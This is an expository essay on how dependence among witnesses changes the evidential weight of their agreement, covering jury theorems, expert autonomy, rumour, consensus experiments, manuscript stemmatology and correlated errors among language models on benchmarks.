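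Two variations on the pot example show what happens if the failure state still has some connection to the truth. If 80% of the pots with the added element are British, the probability falls towards 80% instead of 50% and stays there. If instead the tests on those pots are still slightly more likely to come back positive when the pot is British, the probability falls at first but eventually rises towards 100%. In the first variation, the presence of the added element is a single piece of evidence, and more tests can't add to it. In the second, each test provides new evidence, though it is weak. Similarly, a thousand people repeating the saying about dishonest tanners provided no more evidence than one, but a thousand prejudiced people who each watched the tanners at work would provide much more, as long as what they saw still had some influence on what they said.

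### What the jury theorems promise

Likelihood ratios apply once the reports are in, while the jury theorems are used before anybody has voted, to predict how often a majority will be right. Under Condorcet's assumptions, with every voter equally likely to be right, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. Among villagers who saw the river, the majority in a group of three would be right 90% of the time, and in a group of eleven, 99%.

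The villagers who read the logbook are also fairly competent, each being right 74% of the time. The majority of three is right 82% of the time and the majority of eleven 89%, but no majority does better than 90%, whereas a large enough group would be practically infallible if the villagers were independent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that when all the jurors rely on the same body of evidence, the accuracy of a large jury tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. So if the court's standard of proof is high enough, even an arbitrarily large jury can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For example, with evidence as good as the logbook and even prior odds, a court that insisted on 95% certainty could never convict.

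Dietrich and Spiekermann extend this to common causes that are not evidence, such as the weather. They call a problem easy if the circumstances make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if they make each voter more likely to be wrong. Their theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right on an easy problem and 1 − p on a hard one, and that the votes are independent given the problem. As the number of voters grows, the accuracy of the majority then tends to the share of problems that are easy. The logbook fits these assumptions exactly, since a villager is right 80% of the time when the entry is right and 20% when it is wrong, and 90% of entries are right.

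Larger groups do better than smaller ones if most problems are easy, and worse if most are hard. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to expect that most are easy. A voter who noticed that she was usually wrong about yes-or-no questions could reverse her answers and usually be right. She has to discover her mistakes first, so the argument works for ferry passengers, who will find out whether the ferry runs. It is much weaker for moral questions, where no later event reveals the right answer.

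Even when most problems are easy, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one if a voter's chance of being right on an easy problem differs from the chance of being wrong on a hard one. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that this makes their result fragile. Suppose 60% of problems are easy and each voter gets 99% of those right, while the other 40% are slightly misleading and each voter gets 45% of those right. A single voter is right on 77% of all problems. A very large group is right on nearly all the easy problems, but the voters' slight shared tendency to err makes the majority wrong on nearly all the others, so the group's accuracy is only about 60%.

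### Does thinking for oneself make agreement more reliable?

Condorcet's theorem compares groups of different sizes, so it can't show whether a group whose members think for themselves is more reliable than an equally large group whose members defer to one another. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén gives a separate proof that, other things being equal, agreement is better evidence when the experts are autonomous. An expert is autonomous in his sense if other experts' verdicts do not directly influence hers, although she may listen to their arguments and judge them for herself.

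Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. If two villagers each say yes 50% of the time and both say yes 34% of the time, their dependence is 0.34 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 1.36. Dellsén treats the group with the lower figure as more autonomous. To keep the comparison fair, he assumes that each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the claim, and that the two groups are equally likely to accept the claim unanimously if it is true.

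By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim is true, given that everyone accepts it, is its prior probability times the probability of unanimous acceptance if it is true, divided by the overall probability of unanimous acceptance. The first two numbers are the same for both groups. The third is higher for the more dependent group, so that group's agreement is worth less.

Wright accepts the algebra but argues that the conclusion comes entirely from the second assumption. Members of the more dependent group are more likely to agree overall. If they are no more likely than the others to agree on a truth, all of their extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If Dellsén had assumed instead that the two groups were equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the same algebra would have shown that the more dependent group was more reliable.

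Suppose there are two pairs of experts, each expert is right 80% of the time, and the prior odds are even. The autonomous pair both accept the claim 64% of the time if it is true and 4% of the time if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16 and an overall rate of 34%. The more dependent pair both accept it 40% of the time overall. If they accept it 64% of the time when it is true, as Dellsén assumes, they must accept it 16% of the time when it is false, and their ratio is 4. But they could instead accept it 76% of the time when it is true and 4% when it is false, for a ratio of 19. Each expert's accuracy and the pair's dependence are the same in both versions.

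Dellsén's reason for the assumption is that a group might be more likely to agree on a truth simply because its members know more, and a fair comparison should rule this out. Wright replies that we could rule it out by requiring each expert to be as accurate as their counterpart, but then the proof no longer works. Dellsén answered, in correspondence that Wright reports, that the comparison concerns only cases in which both groups have already agreed, so it doesn't matter whether dependence would have helped one of them reach a correct agreement sooner. But the ratios of 4 and 19 also take the agreement as given, and how much it is worth still depends on how often we assume the pair would have agreed on a truth or a falsehood.

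Dellsén also offers a weaker assumption, under which the autonomous group may be less likely to agree on a truth as long as its advantage in autonomy is proportionally larger. This doesn't help, because if individual experts are equally likely to accept the claim, the weaker assumption is algebraically equivalent to the conclusion.

Wright is therefore correct about the proof, and the ferry example shows this more simply. Two villagers have a dependence of 1.36 in all three networks, but their agreement has a ratio of 16 if they watched the river, 5.8 if they read the logbook and 1 if they heard the rumour. Dellsén's measure depends only on how often witnesses accept a claim, which is not enough to determine how often they are right.

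Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, but his argument concerns reasoning rather than probability. An expert who simply defers to a colleague does not use her own skills and knowledge, which might have revealed a mistake. Groups that examine a claim from more critical viewpoints are less likely to accept it in error, a mechanism he calls critical triangulation. This is also a reason to prefer groups whose members have different training. Three economists from the US Federal Reserve may each think independently about a policy's effect on unemployment and all overlook something a sociologist would have noticed.

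This makes false agreement rarer, but as Wright acknowledges, it doesn't automatically make agreement more reliable. Additional viewpoints also make true agreement rarer, because somebody may mistakenly object to a true claim. Agreement becomes better evidence only if the additional viewpoints reduce false agreement by a larger proportion than true agreement. Wright thinks they usually would if the additional people really are experts.

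Dellsén's paper makes a practical suggestion that still holds even though the proof fails. A doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she privately gives her colleague's view some weight. The patient can then combine the two assessments without counting the first one twice.

### When dependent reports tell us more

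So far, dependence has mostly made agreement worth less. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, prove that dependence can also make reports worth more, if we hear from only some of the witnesses or if the witnesses contradict one another. They also found that people untrained in probability accept the assumptions behind this result but don't see that it follows from them.

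This could happen when we hear from only one witness. If a villager who saw the river tells us that the ferry ran, the likelihood ratio is 4. If she first asked two others who had also seen the river and then gave us the majority view of the three, she will be right 90% of the time and the ratio will be 8.6. Her dependence on the others helps us because we haven't already heard from them.

Suppose that the second of two villagers had a clear view of the river half the time, when he is right 95% of the time, and a poor view the other half, when he is right 65% of the time. On average he is right 80% of the time, like everyone else. The first villager says that the ferry ran. The second knows this and repeats it if his own view was poor, but says what he saw if his view was clear. If he says that the ferry did not run, he must have had a clear view, and the probability that it did not run is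 83%. If he had always reported his own impression, and we did not know how good his view was, the two reports would have cancelled out and left the probability at 50%. But his agreement is less informative when he sometimes repeats the first report. If both say that the ferry ran, the ratio is 7.4, compared with 16 if he had never spoken to the first villager.

Relying on one source repeatedly can also be better than using several. Pilditch and colleagues describe a 2003 result by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about measuring devices of uncertain reliability. Two positive readings normally support a claim more if they come from different devices. But repeated positives from one device also make it more likely that the device works, and sometimes this outweighs the advantage of using different devices.

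Suppose a cheap detector has a 10% chance of working perfectly. Otherwise it is broken, and each reading has a random 20% chance of being positive. Two positive readings from the same detector have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, while one from each of two such detectors has a ratio of 2.4. A broken detector would seldom give two positives in a row, so if a detector does this, we should suspect that it works. A rumour has the opposite effect, because the villagers who repeat it would agree even if it were false. The value of repeated agreement therefore depends on how consistent a bad source would be.

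### When the full calculation is impossible

Some writers on argumentation have proposed simpler rules, such as treating a conclusion supported by several independent arguments as only as well supported as the strongest argument alone would make it. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this rule gives no weight to thousands of additional witnesses if each is slightly less reliable than the first. In the ferry example, the rule would give a probability of 80% after three observers' reports, the same as after one, instead of 98.5%. A rule that discarded every dependent report would be no better, since the logbook readers do provide evidence.

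But the exact calculation is seldom possible either. We rarely know who has talked to whom beyond the people we hear from ourselves, and even thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations of values. Causal networks greatly reduce the number of probabilities we have to specify, but exact calculation still becomes impractical as a network grows. Simulations of social networks often avoid these problems by having each simulated person treat all sources as independent, so the simulated people count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

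Pilditch and colleagues argue that a deeper obstacle remains even in a tiny network that we know completely. When Danny passed on what Alex and Jessie had told him about the storm, we had to supply the probabilities of his responses ourselves, and those figures leave out how he decides what to say. In one simulation model, for instance, people assert a claim only if their confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise say nothing. We could instead use what Danny ought to have concluded, but then we would be modelling an ideal Danny rather than the real one.

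This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise figure for the value of a widespread opinion, but less serious if we need only an upper limit. Let b be the probability that all the witnesses would have said yes if the claim were false. The probability that they would all have said yes if it were true can't be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio can't be more than 1 ÷ b. When there was a 50% chance that the villagers were repeating a rumour, and a 50% chance that the rumour would be that the ferry ran, b was at least 25%, so no number of villagers could have produced a ratio above 4.

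The same limit applies to friends, newspapers and language models with correlated errors, and we can use it without drawing the whole network. If we think there is a 5% chance that a shared source would have led everyone to make a claim even if it were false, the likelihood ratio for their agreement can't exceed 20, however many of them there are. To estimate that chance rather than guess it, we have to find out how the witnesses came to make the claim.

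## Finding out how each witness came to the claim

The value of the villagers' agreement about the ferry depended on whether they had watched the river, read the logbook or heard a rumour, and a listener could not tell which from their answers alone. The listener also has to ask about provenance, which is how each witness came to hold or repeat the claim. Historians and courts asked about provenance long before anyone drew a causal network.

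### Documents that count as one

The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set out the usual rule in their *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). When several documents agree, the historian has to find out whether their authors observed the event separately or took their accounts from one another, and documents drawn from one source count as one. If five chronicles say that plague reached a town in April, but four of the chroniclers copied the fifth, the historian has one report of the plague. Similarly, if a soldier described a battle in a letter, a diary and a memoir, the three documents count as one observation.

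Langlois and Seignobos also held that agreement proves more when it is limited to a few points. People who watch the same event separately notice and remember different things, so two accounts that match in every detail probably have a common source. If two letter writers disagree about the weather and the number of soldiers but both say that the bridge was down, their letters are better evidence about the bridge than two identical letters would be.

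Counting copies as one witness gives too little weight to a copyist who could have corrected a mistake, as Chad could have when he checked Beth's exam answer. For example, a monk who had lived through the plague and copied the passage without changing the month gives some extra support to April.

### Contact between witnesses

Lawyers can question their witnesses, which historians usually can't. In the Greek version of the Book of Daniel, two elders swear that they caught a married woman, Susanna, with a lover in her garden. Daniel separates the elders and asks each which tree the couple were under. One says a mastic tree and the other an oak, and the assembly frees Susanna. The elders had agreed on the accusation but not on all its details. Many courts still keep witnesses out of the room until they testify, so that they can't fit their evidence to what others say.

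Witnesses may have talked at the scene, so a lawyer deciding how much weight to give their agreement will ask what each of them saw personally, who else was there, and whether they have discussed the event since. If they have, the lawyer will ask who spoke first. The lawyer will also ask what each witness told the police before any discussion, and whether the witness had seen a picture of the suspect before identifying him.

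Witnesses often discuss what they saw with each other. *Seeing and Believing*, an article on courtroom myths in the psychology magazine In-Mind, cites a British survey in which 88% of witnesses to a crime said that other witnesses had been present. More than half of those had discussed the crime and details of the suspect with another witness. Without realising it, people add details they have heard from others to their own memory of the event, or leave out details of their own. The group often settles on the version given by its most confident member. The others' accounts may become more accurate if that person is right, but they will all contain the same errors if that person is wrong.

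Asking witnesses about their conversations is not enough, as the case of Kirk Bloodsworth shows. Five eyewitnesses helped convict him of raping and murdering a child in 1984. He was sentenced to death, but he was innocent. In-Mind finds no obvious evidence that the five had influenced one another, but several had seen him in handcuffs on the evening news before they picked him out of a line-up. One boy had first picked a different man, but two weeks later his mother rang to say he had been too afraid to identify Bloodsworth.

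In a causal network of this case, arrows run from the news broadcast to several of the identifications. An identification that resulted from seeing Bloodsworth under arrest adds nothing to whatever reasons the police had for arresting him.

The same article cites a review of 190 wrongful convictions, in which 36% of the innocent defendants had been picked out by more than one eyewitness. This shows that mistaken agreement happens, but not how often witnesses who agree are mistaken. To work that out, we would also need to know how often several witnesses correctly identify a guilty person.

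### Does being a rumour make a claim less credible?

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman gave the older view in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). They defined a rumour as a claim that passes from person to person, usually by word of mouth, without secure standards of evidence. In their experiments, one person described a picture to a second who could not see it, the second described it to a third, and so on. Most details soon disappeared, and the rest shifted towards what the tellers expected. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man on a train. In later descriptions the razor was often in the Black man's hand, because the tellers' shared prejudice had distorted what began as an accurate observation.

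Coady's reply to Goldman touched on rumours, and he defended them at greater length in another 2006 essay, *Rumour Has It*. He argued that a claim is not less credible just because it is a rumour. By his definition, a rumour has to pass through a number of people, but it need not be badly supported.

Part of this disagreement is about the definition. If rumours lack secure evidence by definition, calling a story a rumour implies that it is poorly supported. If the word describes only how the story travelled, we have to find out how being passed along affected it. We can't settle this with Allport and Postman's experiments, because their participants had to pass on whatever they heard. Outside the laboratory, people can ask questions and decline to repeat a story they don't believe.

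Suppose a story reaches us through five people, each of whom repeats 90% of the true stories they hear and 80% of the false ones. If they judge separately and don't change the story, its reaching us has a likelihood ratio of (90 ÷ 80)⁵, or 1.8, in addition to whatever evidence the story started with. But false stories may be more entertaining. If each person repeats 80% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.55, and the story's reaching us is evidence against it. If all five would reject a story only for the same reason, such as that it sounded absurd, passing all five is little more evidence for it than passing one.

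Coady is therefore right that we can't tell how credible a claim is just from knowing that it's a rumour. But retelling can distort a story, and most of us would rather hear from the person who was there. His argument is strongest when the people who pass on a story know something about the subject and have something to lose if they're wrong.

### Do listeners discount a repeated source?

A listener who learns that several witnesses share a source still has to take this into account. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, and the results are mixed.

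In *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) used a task in which the right answer can be calculated. Their 123 participants read about a red urn, with five-sixths red balls and one-sixth blue, and a blue urn with the opposite proportions. An experimenter pours one of the urns into a bag. Three informants say it was the red urn, and then the participant sees a blue ball from the bag. In one version, the informants draw separate balls in separate rooms. In another, they again draw separate balls, but each hears what the previous ones said. In the third, they all look at the same ball.

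Assume that the informants always name the likelier urn, and trust their own ball if the evidence is evenly balanced. Each red ball has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the red urn, and the participant's blue ball cancels one red ball. If the informants drew separately, two red balls are left over, so the probability that it was the red urn is 96%. If they heard one another, the third would have said "red" whatever she drew, because the first two answers outweighed her own ball. Her answer therefore adds no evidence, and the probability is 83%. If they all saw the same ball, the participant's ball cancels it and the probability is 50%.

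Participants sided with the informants less when all three had seen the same ball. They made no clear distinction between informants who had heard one another and informants who had not, but the correct answers for those two cases are also closer together. In a further experiment with 124 people, Whalen and colleagues made the correct answers differ more by adding a special ball to each urn that revealed which urn it came from, and by having the third informant disagree with the first two. If she had heard them and disagreed anyway, she had probably drawn the special ball. Participants sided with the majority less often in this case than when the informants had answered separately.

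In another experiment, people gave more weight to three informants who had all looked at the same ball than to a single informant who reported on it. This would be a mistake if informants never misreported what the ball suggested. If they sometimes did, three reports would be slightly better evidence than one, as they were when the villagers misremembered the logbook.

### The illusion of consensus

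Unlike the urn task, news articles rarely make clear who saw what. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people fake articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting that it would continue to improve, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it wouldn't. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

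Four more experiments, each with 240 new participants, varied the design. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than those of people who had read one article on each side.

| Claim and participants | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will continue to improve | 15 points | 13 points |
| Sweden should approve a tax policy, as argued in student essays | 12 points | 11 points |
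| Japan's economy, rated after participants had identified the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
| Japan's economy, rated by people who had called separate sources more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| A bear was on a school campus | 23 points | 4 points |

In the first four rows, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that people treat the two cases as equal. The fourth row compares groups of only about 40 people each, so its 6-point gap could easily be real. In the third experiment, Yousif and colleagues found a significant difference after removing the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings. Still, in all four rows, citing a single source four times raised confidence by more than 10 points compared with citing it once. Participants could identify the sources they had seen at well above chance, so they hadn't simply overlooked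 the names.

In the bear case, by contrast, people who read four articles relying on one student's sighting were hardly more confident than people who read a single article. Yousif and colleagues conclude that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly.

Four economists may also make the same forecast about Japan because they all used the same government statistics. A reader who suspected this would be right to give the four little more credit than one. Four students who each saw a bear, by contrast, had separate evidence.

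Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*. They repeated the tax experiment and told some participants that the different sources had used different data and methods. These participants found four sources more convincing than one source cited four times. They then showed 200 people invented social media posts about an election in a fictional country. Four posts reported that one candidate was ahead, citing either one polling company or four, and another post favoured an opponent. When it was clear that the pollsters had worked separately, four polls convinced people more than one poll reported four times. A follow-up with 365 people had the same result, whether the posts came from news outlets or individuals.

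Making the separate sources clearer explains why four polls gained an advantage, but not why hearing about one poll repeatedly persuades people. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), the university's account of the research, reports that participants still didn't discount the repetition completely and offers two possible reasons. Repetition may make a claim feel familiar, which has no bearing on whether it is true. Or people may assume that several outlets cite the same expert because she is the best qualified. That would be reasonable if the outlets had compared experts before choosing her, but not if they had copied one another.

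### Citing a source and relying on it

Two people who cite the same article didn't necessarily get their opinions from it, since one may have held the opinion for years and added the link afterwards. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, asked 111 people to rate 12 claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged, before and after reading four posts about each. Every post gave the writer's own opinion and shared a news story. Participants moved towards the opinion in the posts by about as much when all four writers shared one story as when they shared four different ones.

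Perhaps the four writers had distracted participants from the sources. In a second experiment, with 109 people, the same person wrote all four posts, and the number of news stories behind them still made no difference. Participants gave less weight to a shared source only in a third experiment, in which the writers discussed it and made clear that it had influenced them. This is partly reasonable, since a shared link is weak evidence that the writers came to the claim in the same way. But it doesn't explain why one person repeating one story was as persuasive as the same person citing four.

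The number of repetitions also matters. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people one post against genetically modified crops and up to ten in favour, asking them to rate their confidence again after every three. The favourable posts cited either the same expert each time or a different one. Among the 132 people whose answers were analysed, confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups at first, then levelled off for those who kept seeing the same expert while it kept rising for the others. A second experiment, with 146 people and mostly negative posts, had the same pattern.

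We should expect levelling off when many people report one source, as in the calculation where more and more villagers had read the logbook. But in that calculation, separate observation already had a clear advantage with two villagers, while these participants needed more posts before they distinguished between the two cases.

Averages also hide differences between people, so a small average preference for separate sources can come from a minority who care about them a great deal. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister and colleagues (2025) asked 78 American adults to judge 60 real-world claims. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, but for most it made no difference whether the consensus came from separate sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% of the participants consistently found separate sources more convincing.

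### Noticing dependence without using it

Some of these participants may not have realised that the sources were connected. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) asked about this directly in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*. Their 80 participants read about a patient who might have a tumour and a suspect who might be guilty, each with a starting probability of 10%. In each story, a novice investigator who is right 80% of the time and a senior investigator who is right 95% of the time both reported that the patient had the tumour or the suspect was guilty. In one story, the second investigator had read the first one's report before starting work.

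On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 on average if the investigator had read the first report and 11 if not. But their final estimates averaged 84% and 87% in the two cases, a difference that was not statistically significant.

If the investigators work separately, the correct answer is 89%. The story leaves out how much the first report swayed the second investigator. If he copied it half the time and otherwise worked alone, the probability would be 76% with the senior reporting first and 45% with the novice reporting first. People who rated the dependence higher revised their beliefs slightly less after the second report, so knowing about the dependence had some influence, but far too little if he copied half the time.

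In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch varied three kinds of connection between witnesses in a story about a warehouse fire. An investigator, Eric, examines an oily rag and reports arson. Two more investigators, Robert and Jimmy, then give their opinions. They work for Eric's company or for other companies, and examine the same rag or different evidence. Robert has read Eric's report, but Jimmy has not.

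Before reading the new reports, most participants said they would rather hear from Jimmy. The preference was strongest when the investigators shared a company and evidence. When both were different, more participants thought Robert and Jimmy would be equally useful. But once the reports arrived, how participants changed their estimates depended on whether the new report agreed with Eric's. They changed them by about the same amount whether Robert or Jimmy had written it, and it made no clear difference whether the writer shared a company or a piece of evidence with Eric.

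Everyone in the experiment read Robert's report and then had to imagine not having seen it while judging Jimmy's, which could have made the comparison less clear. Madsen and colleagues report recruiting 480 people, excluding 35 and analysing 465, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. But the main result fits that of Strittmatter and colleagues. People can prefer an independent witness when choosing whom to ask, and then fail to give that witness's answer more weight. Someone assessing an agreement would do better to write down who relied on whom and work out the likelihood ratio than to trust an overall impression.

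### Unsound starting points and forgotten sources

Even a complete record of who told whom doesn't show that the first person was right. A historian who traces five chronicles to one monk still has to ask how the monk knew about the plague. He may have buried the victims himself or guessed the month years later. In the urn experiments, participants knew how often a ball would point to the wrong urn because the experimenter had told them what the urns contained. To find out how often the monk was wrong, the historian needs to check his reports against evidence that doesn't come from the witnesses being tested. A dated burial register might provide this for the plague.

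It may also be impossible to find out how a witness came to a claim. A witness who has absorbed someone else's detail into her own memory will say in good faith that she saw it, and questioning her more carefully may only make her more confident. A record of what she said before she talked to anyone helps, but no such record exists for most of what people believe. Few of us could say who first told us that Napoleon was short, or that it is wrong to break a promise. Researchers face a similar problem when they try to trace a language model's answers to particular training texts. When nobody can say where a claim came from, historians look for mistakes that the witnesses share, because people who copy a text often copy its errors.

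## Using shared mistakes to detect a shared source

Two pupils who sit next to each other in a geography test both write that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Their teacher learns almost nothing about whether one copied the other, because pupils who know the answer agree without copying. If both had written Wagga Wagga, the teacher would have good reason to suspect copying, since two people are very unlikely to arrive at that answer separately.

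The teacher is using the shared-error test, which means inferring a common source from mistakes that witnesses share. The truth can explain why people agree on a correct answer, but agreement on a wrong one needs another explanation, which may be copying, a common misconception or coincidence. If both pupils had written Sydney, the teacher should hesitate to conclude that they copied, because Sydney is Australia's largest city and many people assume it is the capital.

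### Family trees of manuscripts

Scholars who edit ancient books have used this test since the nineteenth century. The author's own copy is nearly always lost, and the surviving handwritten copies disagree. Before choosing between them, an editor tries to work out which copies descend from which. People often call this Lachmann's method, after the German classicist Karl Lachmann, although the University of Zurich's *Stemmatology* points out that he wrote no theory of it. The French scholar Gaston Paris established the idea of common errors in the 1870s, and Paul Maas wrote the first manual in 1927.

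Paolo Chiesa gives a real example in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). After the emperor Claudius died in AD 54, Seneca wrote a satire about him. Its three main manuscripts are now in St Gallen, London and Valenciennes, and none is the source of another. The St Gallen manuscript is the oldest, but one of its lines contains nonsense where the other two have the correct words, so their copyists could not have taken those words from it. Editors call this a separative error, and the University of Helsinki's *Error, separative* says an error counts only if a later copyist could not have corrected it by guesswork. The Valenciennes manuscript has errors of its own, so it isn't the source of the London one, and the London manuscript is too recent to be the source of either.

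In one scene, the emperor Augustus asks what he can say about "tot ac talibus viris", the many distinguished men whom Claudius had killed. The St Gallen manuscript has these words, but the London and Valenciennes manuscripts both have "actibus" instead of "ac talibus", which makes no sense there. Two copyists are unlikely to have made this slip separately, so both manuscripts probably descend from a lost one that contained it. Where London and Valenciennes agree against St Gallen, they therefore count as one witness rather than two, as would fifty copies of the lost manuscript.

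Some shared errors are not evidence of a shared source. The London and Valenciennes manuscripts also both have "nimium", a common word meaning "too much", where Seneca wrote the rarer "mimum", a mime. Chiesa thinks two copyists could easily have made this substitution independently. A mistake that any attentive copyist would correct is not much use either, because a copyist may have removed it from some manuscripts that belong to the family.

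### Useful and arbitrary similarities

Biologists have a similar problem when they ask whether two species share an ancestor. Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* that similarities are evidence of common ancestry, but that adaptive similarities, those that help a species survive, are "almost valueless" as evidence. Whales and fish both have streamlined bodies, but that shape benefits any large animal that lives by swimming, so the two groups could have acquired it separately. Humans and monkeys both have tail bones, but humans can't use theirs as a tail, so inheritance from an ancestor with a tail better explains the similarity.

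The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed Darwin's reasoning in *Did Darwin write the Origin backwards?* (2009) and assessed it in *Common Ancestry* (2024) using the Law of Likelihood, which holds that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more probable. Suppose a species has probability p of acquiring some trait, and that two species with a common ancestor either both inherit the trait or both lack it. The probability that both species have the trait is then p if they share an ancestor and p × p if they don't, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a common ancestor is 1/p. This ratio is about 1.1 for a trait so useful that 90% of comparable species acquire it, and 100 for a trait that 1% would acquire.

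Sober and Steel (2015) find Darwin's claim reasonable for some adaptive similarities but not for others. One reason is that a useful trait can still be unlikely. If a problem has a thousand equally good solutions, two species that share one probably inherited it. Lewens, in *Backwards in Retrospect*, likewise argues that we could sometimes infer common ancestry even if natural selection were the only important force in evolution.

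How strongly a match between witnesses suggests a common source depends on how likely they were to match without one. Shared mistakes are useful because there are usually many ways to be wrong, so independent witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. A match can also reveal a common source when it contains no mistakes. If two pupils hand in the same excellent essay, word for word, the teacher can infer copying.

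### One of nine wrong answers

Suppose each question on a test has ten options, one of them correct. Two pupils are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options. The teacher suspects that the second pupil copied every answer from the first.

If the first pupil's answer is right, a copier will certainly match it and an independent pupil has an 80% chance of doing so, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of copying. If the first pupil's answer is wrong, a copier will still certainly match it, but an independent pupil has only a 2.2% chance of choosing that option (20% divided by nine), so the ratio rises to 45.

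But the ratio of 45 may be too high, because it assumes that an independent pupil has only a 20% chance of being wrong, and both pupils could easily get a hard question wrong. A cautious teacher would look only at questions that both got wrong and check how often they chose the same wrong option. Independent pupils would do this one time in nine, so each match has a ratio of 9. If the probability of copying starts at 1%, one match raises it to 8%, two raise it to 45% and three to 88%.

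Even a ratio of 9 is too high if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that on each question one wrong option attracts 60% of mistakes, as Sydney might, and each of the other eight attracts 5%. A match on the tempting option has a ratio of only 1.7, while a match on one of the others has a ratio of 20. Two pupils who never saw each other's papers would choose the same wrong option 38% of the time when both were wrong, instead of 11%.

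### Shared mistakes among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues applied the cautious version of the test to multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than expected at random.

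Some of these models have a known common source. Two Meta models, one of which adds image processing to a related text model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Those two models were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and chose different wrong answers on only about four. Tempting wrong options are very unlikely to explain so much agreement. The models may share a component, or the leaderboard's records may contain a mix-up.

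Models from the same company matched more often on both leaderboards. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the connections they could identify.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

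CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of ten-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong option 0.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 64.4%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is (75 − 64.4) ÷ (100 − 64.4), or about 0.30. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just the option it ranks highest.

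Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models. They were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains much of the trend, and they leave its cause open.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 newer models on 305 questions with four options each. They report that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but they don't say how much agreement to expect by chance. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone could produce a high figure. Two models choosing randomly between the three wrong options would average 67%,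 and any question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

When the 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study voted, the most popular answer was right on 84.3% of questions. Fifteen independent models with the same accuracies would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. This gap is better evidence of shared mistakes than the vote's failure to match the best single model, which was right on 90.5% of questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but it would help someone who didn't know which model was best, because the average model was right on only 74.6%.

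Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The strongest models grouped together regardless of which company made them, and Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that shared answers reflect shared competence more than shared training. But the two most accurate models were right on 90.5% and 86.9% of questions, so they had to agree on at least 77% however they were trained. An editor drawing a family tree of manuscripts would set those correct answers aside and compare only the mistakes.

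Numerical estimates allow a different comparison because their errors can have a size and a direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, different models' average errors on each question still had a correlation between 0.60 and 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

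In the same study, combining thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by at least 74%. When copies of a model were given one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed.

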